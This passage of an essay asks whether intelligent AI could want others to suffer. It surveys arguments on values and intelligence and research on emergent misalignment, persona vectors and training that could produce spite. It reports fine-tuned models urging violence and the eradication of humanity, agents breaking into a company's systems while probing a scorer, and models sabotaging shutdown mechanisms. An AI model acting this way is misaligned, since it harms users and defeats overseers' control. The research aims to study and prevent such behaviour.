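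A more technical argument is that we can't always tell from an agent's behaviour which part comes from its beliefs and which from its values. Suppose a torturer thinks a prisoner is equally likely to be sensitive to pain or numb. A plan is worth 10 to him if the prisoner is sensitive, and 4 if he is numb, because it would still humiliate him. On average, the plan is worth 7. A second torturer thinks the prisoner is twice as likely to be sensitive as numb, but cares half as much about what happens to a sensitive prisoner, so in that case the plan is worth only 5 to him. His average is two-thirds of 5 plus one-third of 4, or about 4.7. This is two-thirds of 7, and the same ratio holds for every plan, so the two men will always make the same choices.

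Intelligence affects beliefs, so if we can describe the same agent with different mixtures of beliefs and values, it is harder to claim that its values are separate and unaffected by intelligence. Taylor considers this argument weaker than her one about limited minds. It also does little to blur the difference between cruelty and kindness, because both torturers want more pain, even though they differ in how much they care about it in each case.

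Taylor notes that we could go further and describe all agents as wanting the same thing and differing only in their beliefs about how to get it. A sadist would then be someone who believes that suffering provides what everyone wants. This resembles Socrates' view. But the description offers hope of changing the sadist only if he could learn something that would count against his belief, and it doesn't specify what that would be.

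Taylor's arguments mainly challenge the claim that a malevolent agent would be no harder to build than a benevolent one. If values and intelligence develop together, we can't assume that we could reverse a kind agent's goal without damaging anything else. Some combinations of values and intelligence will also be more natural than others, which affects how likely they are. But her arguments don't show that the natural combinations are kind, and they give little reason to think that a malevolent agent is impossible.

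### Intelligence that already contains values

Heylighen thinks that intelligence needs values to work. He traces the values of living things to the need to stay alive. For example, natural selection has given animals a sense of taste that makes them spit out a bitter berry before its poison can kill them. Such values direct a creature's attention. Language models, the AI systems that learn from huge amounts of human writing, have no such needs, and Heylighen argues that they have no goals of their own. But they absorb human values from that writing, which helps them identify what is relevant. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

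He adds that an intelligence with its values removed would face the "frame problem". Any action has countless possible consequences, and an agent that had to examine them all would never finish. Even 24 yes-or-no questions about a plan can be answered in more than 16 million ways. An AI whose only instruction was to maximize suffering would have to consider whether the colour of the prison walls mattered, and whether a prisoner's cousin might write to a newspaper. A human torturer ignores most such questions because he already has a sense of what matters to people.

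This is a serious objection to the idea that we could build a superintelligence first and add any goal we liked afterwards. It therefore also applies to the claim that malevolence would be no harder to build, at least if building it means adding a malevolent goal to a mind with no other values. But the objection applies equally to an AI whose only instruction is to minimize suffering. And a sadist doesn't need to calculate the greatest possible amount of suffering, because he can pick a victim, hurt them, and see how they react.

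A mind with human values can still be cruel, so Heylighen's argument doesn't rule out a malevolent intelligence. A torturer may know from caring about his own dignity that humiliation hurts. Evolution gave us a desire for revenge as well as love for our children, and people have written a great deal about both. If language models absorb their values from human writing, how likely they are to become malevolent depends on which of these values their training brings out, and researchers can test that by experiment.

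## What trained AI systems show about malevolent goals

Training can make a language model write that humanity deserves to die. This is weak evidence that the model wants anyone dead, because a model can write the same sentence as part of a thriller. A system that wanted others to suffer or die would pursue that goal in many kinds of situation, including some unlike anything in its training, and would try another method when one failed. It would do so even when nobody was rewarding it for harm or had asked it to play a villain. It would also have to remain capable, because the question is about intelligent agents and a model that has become incoherent may produce cruel sentences by accident.

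Causing harm also doesn't show that an AI system wants others to suffer. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how a test's scorer worked (METR, August 2026).

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that can produce the same behaviour: following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, a habit that training rewarded (such as finishing the task), and a genuine internal goal. Its example is models that sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, to unclear instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

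### A reward with the wrong sign

One accident shows how training can reverse a harmless aim. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. People chose the happiest of several continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. A penalty kept the first model's writing close to ordinary English.

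Then a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text while keeping its English natural. The instructions told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

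This is a small, real example of the reversal argument about planners. The system could use what it had learned about people's preferences just as well for the opposite aim, and the model stayed fluent. But the model did only what its training rewarded, and what it produced wasn't suffering. If people had been instructed to mark down every mention of cats, it would presumably have written about cats.

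### From bad code to broad hostility

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model about subjects other than programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

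In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning a model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. The model didn't become misaligned when they fine-tuned it on correct answers in the same subjects, so the bad answers made the difference. Fine-tuning on bad advice made a version of GPT-4o without safety training about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

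The share of misaligned answers varies widely. In the most affected of the first open models, 6 percent of answers were misaligned and a third were incoherent, which makes it hard to tell malice from confusion. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got much clearer results by fine-tuning a model of the same size on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to do dangerous sports. It gave misaligned answers to between 18 and 39 percent of open-ended questions, and fewer than 1 percent of its answers were incoherent. The model trained on dangerous sports wasn't just repeating its training data, because 90 percent of its misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport.

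However, "misaligned" covers much more than malevolence. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promotes something illegal or unethical. When they asked a model fine-tuned on bad car advice for ways to make money fast, its first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Someone might suggest these out of greed, without wishing anyone harm.

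Other researchers doubt the measurements. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different automatic judges and cut-offs, and the misaligned share ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also fine-tuned a model on unpopular tastes in art, which harm nobody, and 5.9 percent of its coherent answers were still scored as misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models, both very large. It usually appeared after the model had learned the narrow task, so stopping training earlier mostly prevented it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

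The effect seems real, since several groups have produced it, but nobody should put much weight on an exact percentage.

### Whether hostility costs ability

If hostile models were always confused, we could learn little about intelligent malevolence from emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues tested this most thoroughly. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen sets of bad examples and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including hostility to humans. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training and also measured the models' general ability.

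The hostility score is the increase in a model's rate of hostile answers after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. For example, if a model gives hostile answers to 10 percent of the questions before fine-tuning and 55 percent afterwards, the rate has risen by 45 points out of a possible 90, so the score is 0.5. The table gives each model's average score over the thirteen trainings.

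| Model | Rise in hostility to humans | Change in ability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.462 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.354 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.254 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.244 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.241 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.235 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.066 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
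| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ministral became the most hostile and lost the most ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. But Llama-3.3-70B became much more hostile and lost less than two points on the ability tests. Four other models became more hostile while doing slightly better on the tests, though Gemma-4-31B became only a little more hostile. When the researchers trained the models on good answers to the same prompts, the scores for bad behaviour hardly rose.

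The models' answers became less coherent. The researchers excluded incoherent answers before scoring hostility, so the hostile answers weren't gibberish, but the remaining answers may not be typical. Each result also comes from a single training run, and other language models judged the answers.

After the models became hostile, they were tested on science questions, arithmetic problems and following instructions. These tests didn't measure whether a model could plan to hurt someone and revise the plan when it failed. The results are therefore evidence that hostile talk and ordinary competence can go together, at least in present models, but only weak evidence about a malevolent agent that plans.

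### An "evil" direction

Researchers have also looked for what changes inside these models. When a model processes text, its artificial neurons produce long lists of numbers. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), an announcement by the AI company, describes a way to find the pattern in these numbers that goes with a character trait. The researchers supply a description of the trait, such as "evil", and a program writes prompts that draw evil answers from the model and prompts that draw ordinary ones. They then work out the difference:

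evil vector = average activity during evil answers − average activity during other answers.

Suppose the model's activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) during evil answers and (1, 2) during the others. The evil vector would be the difference, (4, 0), so only the first number is associated with evil answers. If the researchers add the vector to the model's activity while the model is answering an ordinary question, it starts to talk about unethical acts. So the vector helps cause the evil answers rather than just accompanying them.

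Such a vector captures whatever separates the two sets of answers, which could be a desire for suffering or a tone of voice. The same method also finds vectors for flattery, politeness and humour, so finding one for malevolence does not show that a model fundamentally wants others to suffer.

Anthropic researchers also fine-tuned a model on data that made it evil, then subtracted the evil vector from its activity. The model behaved better but did worse on a test of general knowledge. Anthropic attributes the loss to interfering with the model's activity, so it doesn't show that the model needed its evil to think. The researchers then tried adding the vector during fine-tuning, which they compare to a vaccine. Because the vector already supplied the evil that helped to fit the bad data, the model didn't have to learn it. The resulting model still behaved well and lost little or no ability.

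Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activity down into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. Strengthening one of them made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The texts that activated this feature most were mostly toxic speeches by morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the sources of similar features in open models and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

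### A new aim or an old character

These findings fit the view that the model is imitating a villain. It learned to imitate all kinds of characters, including bad ones, while learning to predict human writing. Fine-tuning then rewards it for harmful advice. An easy way to increase that reward is to strengthen a character who would give such advice, and this character also says that humans should die.

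Wang and colleagues report other evidence for this view. They trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that gave high marks to wrong answers, and it also became misaligned. A mark contains far less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training drew on something already in the model. Its written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy persona". When they strengthened the toxic persona in GPT-4o, it answered like a comically evil character.

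On the other view, fine-tuning has given the model a malevolent aim. Supporters of this view can accept the same account of where the villain came from, since a boy might learn cruelty from films and still grow up to want people to suffer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used models' internal activity to infer which statements they represented as true. Emergent misalignment changed these representations more than training a model to play a character did, and the misaligned models defended their false claims more often when challenged. The paper concludes that role-play "selects a persona", whereas emergent misalignment "partially reshapes a worldview".

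This suggests that emergent misalignment is more than a role the models play. But the experiment examined what the models represent as true, and a model could accept many falsehoods without aiming to make anyone suffer.

The misaligned models also may not have one consistent character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned the same model on six kinds of bad data. Of the versions that gave harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. Those that described themselves as aligned might be lying, as an intelligent tormentor would, or there might be no single character behind both the answers and the self-description.

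Wang and colleagues reversed most of the effect in GPT-4o with only 120 examples of secure code, which suggests that the effect was shallow. But Rao and colleagues found that much of the rapid recovery they saw disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers. Even easy reversal wouldn't prove that the model had no desire for others to suffer, because a sadist would refuse a pill that made him kind, but a model with no control over its training can't refuse to be retrained.

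Safety-trained models are also rather bad at playing villains on request, according to *Too Good to be Bad* (2025). Fine-tuning on bad examples may bring out villainous behavior partly by undoing safety training, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found much the same effect in models without safety training.

An experiment could distinguish the two views by giving a misaligned model a choice between acting like a villain and causing suffering. Researchers could give the model control of a simulated hospital's computers and good reason to believe that the patients are real. It could then put a film villain's speech about the end of humanity on screens that nobody will see, or change a rounding rule in the pharmacy's software so that patients get too little painkiller. It should also be able to make an equally faulty change to the software that hurts nobody,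 in case it has simply learned to write bad code.

If the model kept choosing the painkillers, the researchers could block that method and see whether it found another way to cause harm. They could also make causing harm interfere with its assigned task, and move the test to a school or a farm. For comparison, they would need to test the same model before fine-tuning, with and without instructions to play a villain. The experiments on emergent misalignment can't settle this because they have mostly asked models questions and graded the written answers.

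A sufficiently good imitation might pass the whole test, because an intelligent villain would see that the rounding rule hurts more people. Suppose a model played such a villain consistently for years, whatever the situation, subject or audience. If desiring something means being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about, the model would seem to want others to suffer. On theories that explain desire in terms of pleasure, it might still lack much of what desire requires. The models in these experiments are far less consistent, since even the badly affected ones give acceptable answers most of the time.

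### How training could produce spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe four ways training could give an AI system an intrinsic desire to frustrate others.

The simplest way to train an agent to harm others is to reward relative success. Suppose two agents each earn 10 points in a game, and either can spend 2 of its points to destroy 5 of the other's. An agent that does this finishes with 8 points and its rival with 5. Trainers who keep whichever agent scores higher will keep the destructive one, whereas judging each agent by its own score would count the 2 points it spent as a loss. Among a hundred agents, the strategy fails because harming one rival leaves 98 others with 10 points each. As with spite in animals, selection for harming others is strongest when there are few rivals.

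Spite could also benefit an agent when others know about it, as a herder's reputation for vengeance deters people from stealing his cows. Training could therefore favour agents that really are spiteful if it uses games where others give in to an agent that will fight at a loss.

An AI system might also learn spite from people. If the humans it imitates often retaliate even when retaliating doesn't benefit them, a desire to retaliate is one way for the system to reproduce their behavior.

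The last possibility is that a useful tendency spreads too far. Suppose agents in training all threaten endless punishment for anyone who cheats. The threat works so well that nobody cheats, so the agents never carry out the punishment and training never corrects its harshness. If someone later cheats by accident, the agents may punish them without end. Emergent misalignment is some evidence that tendencies can spread in unexpected ways, since hardly anyone would have predicted that training a model to write insecure code would lead it to talk of killing people.

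These arguments concern what training might do and include no observed cases of spiteful systems. Even if training did produce an agent that always harmed its rivals, the agent might only have learned to win. We could test this by putting it in a game where nobody compares the scores and checking whether it still gave up some of its own points to hurt others. Macé and colleagues themselves aren't sure that anyone can predict which early tendencies will survive as an AI system's final goals.

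They still think some precautions would take little effort. Developers could judge agents by their own scores, replace games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and remove pointless revenge from training examples. They don't want to remove all punishment, because an agent that never punishes is easy to exploit. Developers would therefore need to distinguish agents that punish to deter from agents that are spiteful. One way would be to offer an agent a punishment that lowers its own payoff and deters nobody, as Crockett and her colleagues did with people.
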